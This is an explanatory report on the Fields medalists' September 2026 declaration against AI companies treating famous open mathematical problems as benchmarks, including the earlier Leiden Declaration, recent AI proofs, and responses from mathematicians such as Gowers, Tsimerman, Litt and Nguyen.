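# The Fields Medalists' 2026 Declaration on AI: Training, Authorship and the Transmission of Mathematical Knowledge

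## The September 2026 declaration and the events before it

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" on 11 September 2026. The medal is the best-known prize in mathematics. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which represents mathematicians worldwide, awards it every four years to people under 40. The signatories believe that AI companies are harming mathematics by using its famous unsolved problems to test and advertise their models. Three days before the declaration, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had announced a solution to one of the hardest of those problems. Thousands of people endorsed the declaration within a week, though a few prominent mathematicians chose not to sign it.

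### What research mathematicians do

Research mathematicians try to find out what is true about numbers, shapes and other abstract structures, and why. They often start from a conjecture, a precise statement that looks true but that nobody has proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted facts to the statement, so anyone who accepts the facts and follows the steps must also accept the statement. Conjectures can also turn out to be false, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove one.

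For a long time the most famous conjecture was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, the whole numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes get rarer as numbers grow, but irregularly. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Riemann linked this pattern to a single function, the zeta function. He hypothesised that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one straight line in the plane of complex numbers. Computers checked trillions of these zeros and found every one on the line, but this did not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many more.

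Mathematicians usually post a new proof as a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has vetted it. Most preprints go to arXiv, a free server where anyone can read nearly every modern mathematics paper. They also send the paper to a journal, whose editor asks other experts to check the argument and judge its importance. This process, called peer review, can take months or years for a hard result. A formal proof is an argument written in a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check step by step. The check removes nearly all doubt about the steps, but it can't establish that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians intended. As Yates points out, experts still have to review that.

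Many mathematicians say the purpose of their work is understanding. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, reports in an essay for Boston Review that the word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals that his department sent to the US National Science Foundation this year. He also quotes the Fields medalist William Thurston, who thought that the whole accomplishment of mathematicians was to advance human understanding of mathematics. The 2026 declaration starts from this view, in which a solved problem is a measurable proxy for the real goal.

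### The Leiden Declaration

Others had protested before the medalists. In September 2025 the Lorentz Center at Leiden University, in the Netherlands, hosted a week-long conference on the mechanization of mathematical research. About 60 people from 10 countries attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Harris (2026) recounts in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that 16 of them, including Harris, began drafting a statement of principles at the end of the week. They spent eight months on it and consulted widely. In *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Sloman (2026) reports that Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, said no other short text had involved so much debate.

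On 2 June Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published the outcome as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, with the endorsement of the IMU. They listed what they considered the values of mathematical research and described how AI threatens each one. Some threats concern reliability, because AI systems produce incorrect arguments that look like proofs, and reviewers have trouble telling the difference. Others concern credit, because models trained on published papers often return other people's ideas without citing them. The drafters also objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts before outsiders can evaluate them. Sloman gives an example from 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, more than a year before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed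 journal.

These complaints reflected a larger worry about autonomy. If technology companies pay for much of the work, mathematicians may start choosing questions because machines can handle them, and universities may reward the use of AI for its own sake. The drafters expected students and early-career researchers to suffer most. In several pages of recommendations, they called on mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, search carefully for the earlier work behind a result, and keep both credit and responsibility with humans. They also called on funders to support public laboratories independent of industry, and on governments to regulate AI companies.

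The Leiden text reflects the technology of May 2026 and dated quickly. Its drafters warned policymakers against commercial hype and worried a good deal about failed AI proofs. Three months later, the medalists assumed that AI can solve major problems in many fields and worried mostly about the effects of successful ones.

### AI's results from May to September 2026

The run of results began in May, two weeks before the Leiden Declaration came out, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The blog Silicon Reckoner reports in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* that none of the declaration's drafters had advance notice. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and had conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than *n*. The model's counterexample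 took less than five pages, according to Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, and OpenAI published it alongside comments by nine prominent mathematicians.

A bigger batch of results followed on 1 August (Collas 2026). OpenAI's model had constructed a non-sofic group (Silicon Reckoner, *News, rumors, gossip*). A group describes a collection of symmetries algebraically, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. For more than two decades, nobody had known whether a non-sofic group existed. The batch included nine other results, among them new bounds on how densely equal balls can fill space. "This ruined my morning," wrote Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, in *Mathematicians need to act*. Chu was struck most by the price, roughly $2,000 of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

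Ordinary mathematicians were also noticing the change in their own work. Miek Messerschmidt, who teaches at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, gave Anthropic's AI model Claude a problem on which every previous attempt had failed, and Claude solved it within 30 minutes. Messerschmidt told Coda Story about feeling relieved not to have to go further down a dead end, but also disconcerted.

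On Tuesday 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, with a $1 million prize for the answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and the problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth for ever or can break down in a finite time. According to the company's account in Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, human researchers had worked with around 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for a little under 90 hours. The researchers had started the week before, after hearing a rumour that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had made progress on a related problem. A quarrel over credit broke out at once. Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings*,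 cites a social media post that puts the cost of the effort at $22.5 million, far more than the August work cost.

By December 2026 AI had gone much further. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed on 21 November that several proof-checkers had accepted every step, and that a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced on 20 November, was almost overlooked in the excitement.

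### Terence Tao's change of view

Among the 25 first signatories, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had the longest public record of enthusiasm for AI. Marcus recalls that in an autumn 2024 interview with *The Atlantic*, Tao was sceptical of OpenAI's newest model but hopeful about a future in which people and machines do mathematics together. *Quanta Magazine* called him "The evangelist for AI in mathematics", a phrase repeated by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher and critic of the declaration, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In 2026 Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI.

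Tao's enthusiasm for AI was always qualified. In March, *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) acknowledged that people were questioning the rush to build these tools, which use up finite resources and threaten the livelihoods of skilled workers. He endorsed the Leiden Declaration in June. In late July he spoke in Philadelphia at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the meeting held every four years at which the IMU awards the Fields Medals. He asked the audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks well, and to consider what mathematics would then be for. He wanted mathematicians to decide for themselves where AI belongs. "We should not let external actors define those for us," he said of the rules, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We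 Do Math* (2026).

The tone changed in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao posted three times on Mastodon on 7 and 8 September. He distinguished solving puzzles from having new insights, asked for more transparency, and said he was deeply concerned about what AI would do to mathematics. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, concluded that Tao's views had "radically shifted".

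On Wednesday 9 September, Tao wrote again about the OpenAI video on his blog, now calling it "that infamous advertisement". Howlett (2026) quotes him in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* as writing that things had since become much worse, with companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

That last phrase suggests that by September Tao had lost confidence in the companies. He already had doubts in July about what the field would do with machine proofs, and those doubts were consistent with his earlier interest in AI as a research tool. The text he signed two days later still allows that AI could enhance and speed up "genuine mathematical study and understanding", and says the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology.

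### How the medalists wrote the declaration, and who signed

The medalists had much less time than the eight months the Leiden group had. Tao (2026) introduced the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, writing that it "grew out of discussions between ourselves over the last week". He thought it "unfortunate" that there had been no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had, but the signatories felt the situation was too urgent to wait. If "the last week" means seven days, the discussions began before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement on 8 September, so the announcement would have spurred the declaration but not originated it. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), founded by mathematicians worried about what AI companies are doing to their field, also launched that week, and Howlett reports that its founders were at work before the Navier–Stokes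 news.

The declaration appeared on Friday 11 September on its own website and on Tao's blog, and *Le Monde* published a French version the same day. Tao (2026) also announced it on Mastodon and invited others to sign.

The first signatories' medals range from Pierre Deligne's in 1978 to Yu Deng's in July 2026. All four winners from 2010 signed, including Cédric Villani, as did all four from 2022: Hugo Duminil-Copin, June Huh, James Maynard and Maryna Viazovska. Peter Scholze, Simon Donaldson and Maxim Kontsevich also signed.

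Deng is the only one of the four 2026 medalists on the list, which leaves out John Pardon, Hong Wang and Jacob Tsimerman. A small circle drew up the list in a week, so absence need not mean refusal, and Pardon and Wang may not have been part of the discussions. Tsimerman's case is a little different, because on the day he received the medal he announced that he was leaving to work for OpenAI. Yet Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) portrays him as a man who loves solving hard problems, and being the first to do it, and who fears that mathematics is in jeopardy.

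Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, is the best-known medalist to have publicly declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that "we are facing a crisis" but does not accept that problem-solving matters only as a means to understanding. He adds that he is not joining an opposing camp and that he worries about a bitter split among mathematicians. He had earlier responded to the Leiden Declaration with a blog post as well.

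The medalists' declaration gathered endorsements much faster than the Leiden Declaration had. The Leiden Declaration had a little over 130 signatories when it came out, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, and more than 2,100 nine days later. Its *Signatories* page later showed 4,487. The medalists' declaration had more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September, its fifth day, and nearly 8,000 by 22 September.

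Some of that difference must come from the fame of the first 25 names and from the week in which they published. The two texts also ask for different things. Signatories of the Leiden Declaration endorse a long list of duties, starting with disclosing the use of AI tools in their own papers. The medalists' declaration has no such list and closes by calling on mathematicians, AI companies and society at large to address the problem urgently, without specifying what any of them should do.

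## What the declaration says about students, credit and the passing on of ideas

The full declaration, which Tao reproduced on his blog, has fewer than 1,000 words. The medalists begin with their conclusion that the companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, "is detrimental to the science of mathematics". They then describe how mathematics works and what could go wrong, but they don't set out their reasons in order.

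### The proxy argument

Arranged as premises and conclusions, the central argument looks like this:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is "conceptual understanding and insight". Solving problems is a tool for reaching that goal and a proxy for it.
2. In the past, people could rarely solve a famous problem without finding new ideas, so a solution was "a certain sign" that understanding had grown.
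3. AI can now solve major problems without any person gaining that understanding.
4. A solution is therefore no longer a reliable sign of understanding (from 2 and 3).
5. AI companies nevertheless pursue solutions for their own sake, as benchmarks, and produce them faster and faster.
6. Their efforts may therefore defeat the goal that made solutions worth having (from 1, 4 and 5).

The medalists never state the third premise explicitly. They come closest when they write that AI systems can increasingly produce "the results of such work directly". They also write of "AI-conceived ideas", so they evidently accept that a machine's proof can contain new ideas. They complain that people haven't absorbed these ideas. OpenAI's release of more than 700 research papers on 6 October fits this description. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) credits the papers with "some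 tremendous ideas" but calls them "atrociously written".

The argument is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In colonial Hanoi, for example, officials tried to control rats by paying for their tails. A tail was good evidence of a dead rat as long as nobody had a reason to fake it, but once tails earned money, people cut them off and let the rats go on breeding. Similarly, a proof was good evidence of understanding because hardly anyone could get one without understanding the problem.

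The law also has a mathematical form. Suppose *F*(*x*) is how much a piece of work *x* adds to human understanding, and *G*(*x*) is how many open problems it solves. In past mathematical work, *F* and *G* mostly rose together, so anyone who wanted more understanding could safely aim for more solutions. But two functions that rise together in ordinary cases can reach their maximums in very different places. Someone who tries to maximize *G* with a method no mathematician has used before may produce work for which *F* is close to zero.

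Mathematicians had good reasons to rely on this proxy. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, notes that a proof is either valid or not, which makes progress easy to measure. He says in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that nothing like Lean will ever certify a good explanation. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech in October, Tao (2026) thinks the proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce, but that their abundance made it misaligned.

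Goodhart's law supports the argument only as far as its fourth step. It explains how a measure can become unreliable, but not how the thing it measures could be harmed. The medalists make the stronger claim that the mass production of "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground", but they don't explain how. Tao (2026) had described one way in a Mastodon post three days earlier, on 8 September. He wrote that promising problems had become the scarce resource, because even a rumour that someone was working on one could set off a massive AI effort to solve it. Researchers may respond by keeping their best questions to themselves. The next day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reposted Tao's related remark that good open problems were being mined "in a non-renewable fashion" (the full passage is on Willison's blog).

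AI companies can't use up mathematics, because the supply of problems has no limit, as Tao himself says in the October slides. Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, thinks that if AI solved every problem in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, it would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. But AI companies might still use up the problems that people can currently learn from, which is enough for the medalists' metaphor to hold.

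### Students, credit and transmission

The medalists write that supervisors often give students problems "with the core intention of developing skills", so the answer may matter less than the months a student spends looking for it. If a model can produce the answer in an afternoon, the student may miss that practice, either by skipping the work or because somebody else publishes the answer first. The medalists don't state this risk explicitly. They later add that years of training also teach people to "formulate new questions and ideas".

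Gowers, who didn't sign, gives a good example of what the signatories mean. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with the claim that two cubes never add up to a third. He took the differences between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, these are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and in the next row every number is 6. He found that something similar happens with fourth powers, fifth powers and so on. None of this proved the theorem, but when his teachers reached the topic, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

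Credit is at risk partly because companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly. Authors work out which steps are new, and who deserves credit for the others, while writing up. In a guest post on Tao's blog, *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) describes this as a duty of anyone who proves a theorem. Huiberts thinks OpenAI neglected it in October, when the company spread 372 results over 719 files without proper attribution. An author who skips this step can unintentionally take credit for other people's ideas. The medalists write, without accusing anyone, that the rush to announce results "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

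Haste is only part of the problem. The medalists also mention that AI systems build on "a vast body of previous human work", and the Leiden drafters had already warned that models often return ideas from that work without citing them. So even if companies waited a few weeks, somebody would still have to use that time to trace where the ideas came from.

The medalists write in most detail about transmission, the passing on of ideas from one mathematician to another. After someone solves a famous problem, others study the solution, give talks about it and simplify it. Ideally, the process ends with a textbook from which a graduate student, or even an undergraduate, can learn the result. Decades or centuries later, a few ideas become tools that the whole population uses. People have to do the work at every stage. The medalists think that ideas from AI need the same work, and that without "willing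 mathematicians" to develop them, these ideas "would never become fully alive".

Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, had used similar language about the Leiden Declaration. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, he compared mathematical ideas to children, who need nurturing over many years, and said that he thinks about his own ideas without AI.

The word "willing" is important here, but the medalists don't explain why mathematicians would stop being willing. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, had suggested one reason in April in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He never wrote out the proof, and hoped that some young mathematician would. He now thinks this was a mistake, because claiming the result had "killed the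 incentive for anyone to write it up". A company that announces hundreds of results at once could have the same effect on a much larger scale, leaving others to do the slow work of explanation after the company has received the credit for solving the problems.

### Facts, values and predictions

The claim that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics is a value judgment, so evidence can't settle this part of the argument. Scholze had made the same judgment in June, when Leiden University (2026) quoted him as saying that mathematical research aims at human understanding. Some people at the AI companies also distinguish an answer from an understanding of it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told a Stanford symposium that people might soon outsource thinking but that understanding "you cannot outsource", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. But Gowers and others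 also value solving problems for its own sake.

The claims about the past and present are empirical. Historians can check whether solutions to famous problems brought new insight, and "a certain sign" is probably too strong. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that the proof taught them little about why the theorem was true. The claim that AI can solve major open problems was well supported in September, and later results have strengthened it. After OpenAI's October release, Calegari called AI "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking work in many areas of mathematics. Anyone can check, case by case, whether companies announce results before writing them up properly.

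The medalists give reasons to fear harm, but most of their claims about it are predictions. They write that mass production "could" destroy fertile ground, that forgetting the real goal "may" turn the tool against that goal, and that the chain of transmission "would" be lost if nobody took up AI's ideas. They open by saying that the push "is" detrimental, yet the only harm they describe as already happening is the rushed announcements and the questions of credit that follow. By October Tao was less cautious, and wrote in the slides that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone was "now actively harmful".

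These predictions are hard to test because a healthy field and a declining one could look alike at first. In *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, Maggi (2026) imagines a "dark age" in which scientific output rises spectacularly in the short term while independent human research declines. Counting theorems, the proxy the medalists distrust, would not reveal that decline. A better test would be to track whether new PhDs can do what earlier ones could and whether anyone lectures on AI's proofs.

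### What the medalists concede and leave out

The medalists don't dispute AI's results, as the German site KIberblick noted in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), and they begin by acknowledging them. They also accept that AI could speed up real mathematical understanding, and that the profession "will need to adapt to these changes in several ways", though they don't name any. They object to the race for solutions, and nothing in their argument counts against a mathematician who uses a model to simplify an old proof or find a forgotten paper.

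The declaration proposes no rules for authors or journals and doesn't ask for a moratorium on using AI to attack open problems. It gives no data, such as a count of missing citations or a survey of students, and doesn't name any company or mention the Navier–Stokes problem. Leaving out specifics presumably made it easier for 25 people to agree within days, but it makes the declaration harder to act on than the Leiden Declaration. It also doesn't discuss how universities and journals reward the production of results, an omission that M. Levent Doğan, writing in Proofs and Prompts, considers a wasted chance.

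The last paragraph is a single sentence, in which the medalists write that these issues "must be addressed urgently" by mathematicians, AI companies and society. The Italian mathematics site Maddmaths! described the letter's purpose more mildly in the introduction to its translation, *Appello delle medaglie Fields*, mentioning raising awareness among mathematicians and encouraging discussion. The medalists ask for more than that. They call for action, and discussion among mathematicians would not meet that demand if the companies carried on as before.

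The companies probably have the most to do, because the medalists think the outcome depends largely on "the humans in control of this new technology". The medalists' complaints imply a few obvious steps for the companies, such as taking the time to write up results and cite earlier work, and not treating open problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians would have to find ways of training students when answers are easy to get. It is much less clear what society should do.

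### Mathematics as a test case

The medalists address society because they think other professions will face the same trouble. They call the mathematical community "a miniature version of humanity", and Howlett reports that the AHM also regards mathematics as a test case. Their reasoning here is more general than the proxy argument. In many fields, people gain understanding and learn to ask new questions by spending years learning to produce something. If AI supplies the product directly, they may never gain that understanding or learn to ask those questions.

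In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares this with the decline of library visits. He recalls that people who went to fetch one book often found something more useful on the shelf beside it, and that they lost this benefit when they began looking things up online. Nobody had gone to the library for the neighbouring books, so their value was easy to overlook.

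In his October slides, Tao explains why AI reached mathematics early. People and computers can check proofs objectively, proofs need no laboratory or physical data, and an enormous mathematical literature is available in digital form. These features suit how companies train models, so the companies prioritized mathematical problem-solving. Other fields share some of these features. KIberblick applied the medalists' argument to software development the day after the declaration came out. The theoretical physicist Rikab Gambhir extended it to physics with some bitterness. In his *Why are we even doing all this?* (2026), physicists welcome the free tokens and can at last devote themselves to "publishing papers instead of doing physics".

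The comparison has limits because the features that exposed mathematics to AI first also make it unusual. Tao points out that AI does far worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or lack good data. The proxy argument also doesn't apply to every profession. The medalists see little value in a theorem that nobody understands, but a drug can cure people even if nobody knows how it works, and patients care more about getting well than about what their doctors learned. The argument about training applies much better to other professions. Hospitals will still want doctors who can recognise when a machine has made a mistake, and doctors learn to do that partly by treating patients themselves.

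## Where other mathematicians and AI researchers disagree

Almost none of the declaration's public critics deny that AI has created problems for mathematics. They disagree with the medalists mainly about the purpose of mathematics, and they disagree among themselves about how to deal with AI companies.

### Gowers and the two cultures

About a quarter of a century ago, in his essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", Gowers was already refusing to treat problem-solving as only a means to understanding. He asked readers to weigh the statement that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better against the statement that the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. Nearly every mathematician sees some truth in both, but most lean one way. Those who lean towards the first tend to build large theories, while those who lean towards the second often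 work in fields such as combinatorics, the study of finite structures, where much of Gowers's own work lies. He thought the theory-builders were more fashionable, and he wrote partly to defend the problem-solvers.

In September Gowers described a spectrum of mathematicians from theory-builders to problem-solvers and placed himself towards the problem-solving end. He worries that readers could take the declaration to mean that theory-builders have the right attitude, and he doesn't want to tell "a large fraction of mathematicians, including myself" that their temperament is wrong. He thinks mathematics has so far benefited from having people all along the spectrum, but he is much less certain about the future.

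The medalists could fairly reply that they are describing what mathematics achieves as a whole, which may differ from what motivates the people who do it. A mathematician who proves a theorem mainly to beat a rival still leaves behind a proof that others learn from. Gowers partly anticipates this reply. He suspects that most of the signatories care less about what any one person understands than about the collective understanding that grows, at least in part, out of human activity.

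His correction also doesn't make the crisis smaller. A machine that finds the answer can be welcome to people who just want to know it, but not to those who want to find it themselves. AI probably threatens this second group more directly than it threatens theory-builders.

Gowers called August's AI results "extraordinarily impressive", according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. One was a new bound in Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure must be before some pattern has to appear in it. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime. He also noted that almost all of the most celebrated results so far had been counterexamples. A later result, the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, was not.

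Because critics might suspect a conflict of interest, Gowers discloses that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group. The company gives him free use of its Pro models and has sometimes let him try new ones, typically a few days early. It has never paid him. He also runs a group at Cambridge that tries to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, so the group has lost one of its main motivations. Gowers thinks this gives him more reason to be against AI than for it.

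### What Tsimerman expects to lose

Gowers says his attitude is very similar to one that Jacob Tsimerman expressed in a post on X before announcing his move to OpenAI. According to 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tsimerman said that almost all of mathematical research consists of solving problems.

Tsimerman gave his own field as an example. Its professors, postdocs and students work around the Zilber–Pink conjecture, which generalises the André–Oort conjecture that he helped to prove. They split off special cases, try strategies and look for analogies. If somebody proved the conjecture in general, his main research area would disappear and they would all have to find new problems, a process he described as disorienting, tiring and not always fun. As 量子位 points out, this used to happen very rarely because only another mathematician could prove such a conjecture,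 but a model could now do it at any time.

Tsimerman has acted on this view and stopped taking PhD students because the profession may no longer exist, according to another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026). He is also compiling resources for mathematicians who want to move into AI. He was one of the nine mathematicians who helped check OpenAI's unit distance result in May, and he admitted he had once tried the same idea but gave up because it took too long. He expects AI to surpass people at mathematics soon and considers it a serious threat to society, so he is joining OpenAI to work on safety. The move drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*.

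Tsimerman told reporters in July that he didn't think the profession would continue in its present form. He left open the possibility that it could continue in another form, but didn't describe one in that remark.

One answer to Tsimerman is that fields have done well after their central problem was solved. After Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, number theorists spent the following decades extending his methods. The mathematician Benjamin Antieau, like Calegari, thinks that no number of solved problems could complete the subject. In *Fast math/slow math*, Antieau (2026) writes that mathematics "cannot be solved any more than human experience can be".

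This is a good answer to the claim that mathematics will run out, but Tsimerman is worried about the people who do it. Number theorists could build on Wiles's proof because they still had the next problems to solve. If a model can solve those too, the community may never settle on anything long enough to train a student. Antieau himself calls the fear of AI "fundamentally economic". Mathematicians are afraid that their students won't find jobs and that universities and funding agencies will abandon them, and the inexhaustibility of mathematics does little to ease those fears.

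### Litt's two futures

Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, where Tsimerman was also a professor, makes an equally strong assumption about AI. He expects that it will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics. But he thinks that if people value human understanding, there will be more need for human mathematicians than ever.

In August, Sébastien Bubeck asked Litt to speak at an OpenAI summit on the future of mathematics about what everyone there would like to avoid. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) first described a bad future in which mathematical progress stalls even though the machines are superb. He stressed that this wasn't a prediction, but he began with changes already under way. The number of combinatorics papers on arXiv each week had risen dramatically. On MathOverflow, where mathematicians answer one another's research questions, there were fewer questions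 and fewer answers, and he could find no encouraging statistics there.

The models were also duplicating one another's work. Three groups proved Feige's conjecture, a statement about sums of random quantities, almost simultaneously and in very similar ways, and two disclosed that AI had found the proof. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. An internal OpenAI model then replicated it. Litt thinks much of this work adds almost nothing to mathematics beyond showing that existing models can solve the problems.

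In Litt's story, the best way to build a career in 2027 is to feed conjectures to a model like coins into a slot machine. A careful person can produce several short papers a day this way, and a careless one many more. Hardly anyone, including their authors, reads them. Mathematicians also stop talking about unfinished work, because a model can reconstruct a whole paper from a few key ideas. Several of Litt's colleagues had already told him that they no longer discuss theirs.

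In this scenario, by 2028 machines cheaply translate the literature into formal proofs and repair many errors. But a formal version can differ from the published text in ways that readers don't notice, so they may be able to trust the statement of an old theorem but not the ideas in its proof. From 2029 the models also build theories and pose conjectures, while universities still reward papers. Litt asks who would engage with all this work, and how anyone would train the next generation.

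Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, published two days after the declaration, takes a hopeful view. He agrees with Gowers that mathematicians have no common goal. His own goals are to produce and understand high-quality mathematics, and to produce high-quality mathematicians. He imagines a machine that answers most of the pressing questions, asks deeper ones and explains everything beautifully. Even this machine would not by itself produce human understanding of the answers. People would still have to learn the material, and there would be far more of it.

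This thought experiment is stronger than the common argument that people will always be better at asking questions or explaining. Litt warns against relying on such advantages, because the models improve much faster than universities adapt. He would like to preserve learning seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on a professor's door. He is much less attached to journals, peer review and the role of gatekeeper, and calls it absurd to think anything like the present arrangement can survive.

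Litt disagrees with the medalists most clearly about the AI companies. The medalists look to the people in control of AI, while Litt thinks "the basic issue is not the labs' behavior" but the technology itself. He wants a plan that would work even if nobody at the companies acted differently.

One objection to Litt's diagnosis is that OpenAI chose to race for the Navier–Stokes problem, and nothing about the technology forced it to. But Litt notes that existing systems can produce fairly good results for a few dollars, so a student or a hobbyist may soon be able to do what only a company can do today. Restraint by companies would probably help most with the hardest problems and over the next few years, while Litt's diagnosis looks more convincing over a longer period.

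The weaker part of his optimism is its condition that people value human understanding enough to pay for it. A government that funds mathematicians because it wants theorems may stop funding them when a machine supplies the theorems, however much is left to understand.

### Nguyen's defence of machine proofs

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in rejecting the medalists' case. In Proofs and Prompts, he predicts that their objections "will not age well". He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he thinks that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed repeatedly. Mathematicians began with geometric constructions and moved on to symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, took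 many authors several decades and thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen sees AI as the next step in this history.

He adds that expertise has always been selective, since mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. When they build on a machine's proof that a computer has formally verified, they do the same thing with more tools. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, but this could be useful because they would have to decide what is worth understanding.

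Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that if mathematical truths exist whether or not anybody grasps them, as Platonists believe, people should welcome a machine that finds more of them. He compares the great open problems to finding longitude at sea, which once attracted enormous effort and large rewards. Anyone can now find their position by satellite, and nobody misses the old skill. He would also count it as a discovery if some famous problems turned out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power.

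Nguyen is right about how mathematicians work, but his example of the finite simple groups also supports the other side. Someone who cites that classification without reading the proof relies on people who understand parts of it and could say where it might fail or extend. As these experts aged, some began rewriting the proof so that the knowledge wouldn't die with them. A machine's proof may have no such experts, so even after Lean confirms that its steps are valid, somebody still has to learn what they are for.

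Huiberts says that journals normally send badly explained papers back for revision, conferences reject them, and the ideas don't enter the canon until the author fixes the explanation. By that standard, a computer-checked proof is unfinished until someone explains it.

The comparison with longitude also fits poorly with Nguyen's concession that mathematicians want to understand. Sailors wanted to know their ship's position, and satellite navigation gives them exactly that. If mathematicians want to understand, a reliable verdict of "true" gives them only part of what they want. His comparison works better for engineers, who often need a theorem but not its proof.

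A few days earlier, the mathematician Steven Strogatz had described what such comparisons omit, in a post written after the magazine WIRED reported that he began to cry while discussing AI. He is 67, isn't afraid for his job and finds AI exhilarating, and he used ChatGPT to help write the post. Strogatz (2026), in *Wimbledon, the U.S. Open, and the future of mathematics*, thinks he was moved by the subject's 4,000-year history, which he had been trying to convey to the reporter as a conversation between generations. This explains why somebody can enjoy the tools and still feel a loss when answers come from elsewhere, though it wouldn't persuade a Platonist.

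### Why companies solve open problems

Nguyen defends machine proofs, but doesn't explain why a company should spend millions of dollars on them. OpenAI publicly justifies its work by saying that it advances mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) reports that the company made this claim about the papers it released in October, and rejects the claim.

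Companies also have reasons that have little to do with mathematics. A Carnegie Mellon scholar cited by 虎嗅网 thinks companies want mathematicians because general intelligence depends on combining the insight of machine learning with mathematical precision. If so, open problems are partly a training ground. They are also good publicity, since people who can't follow a proof can still understand that a problem went unsolved for decades.

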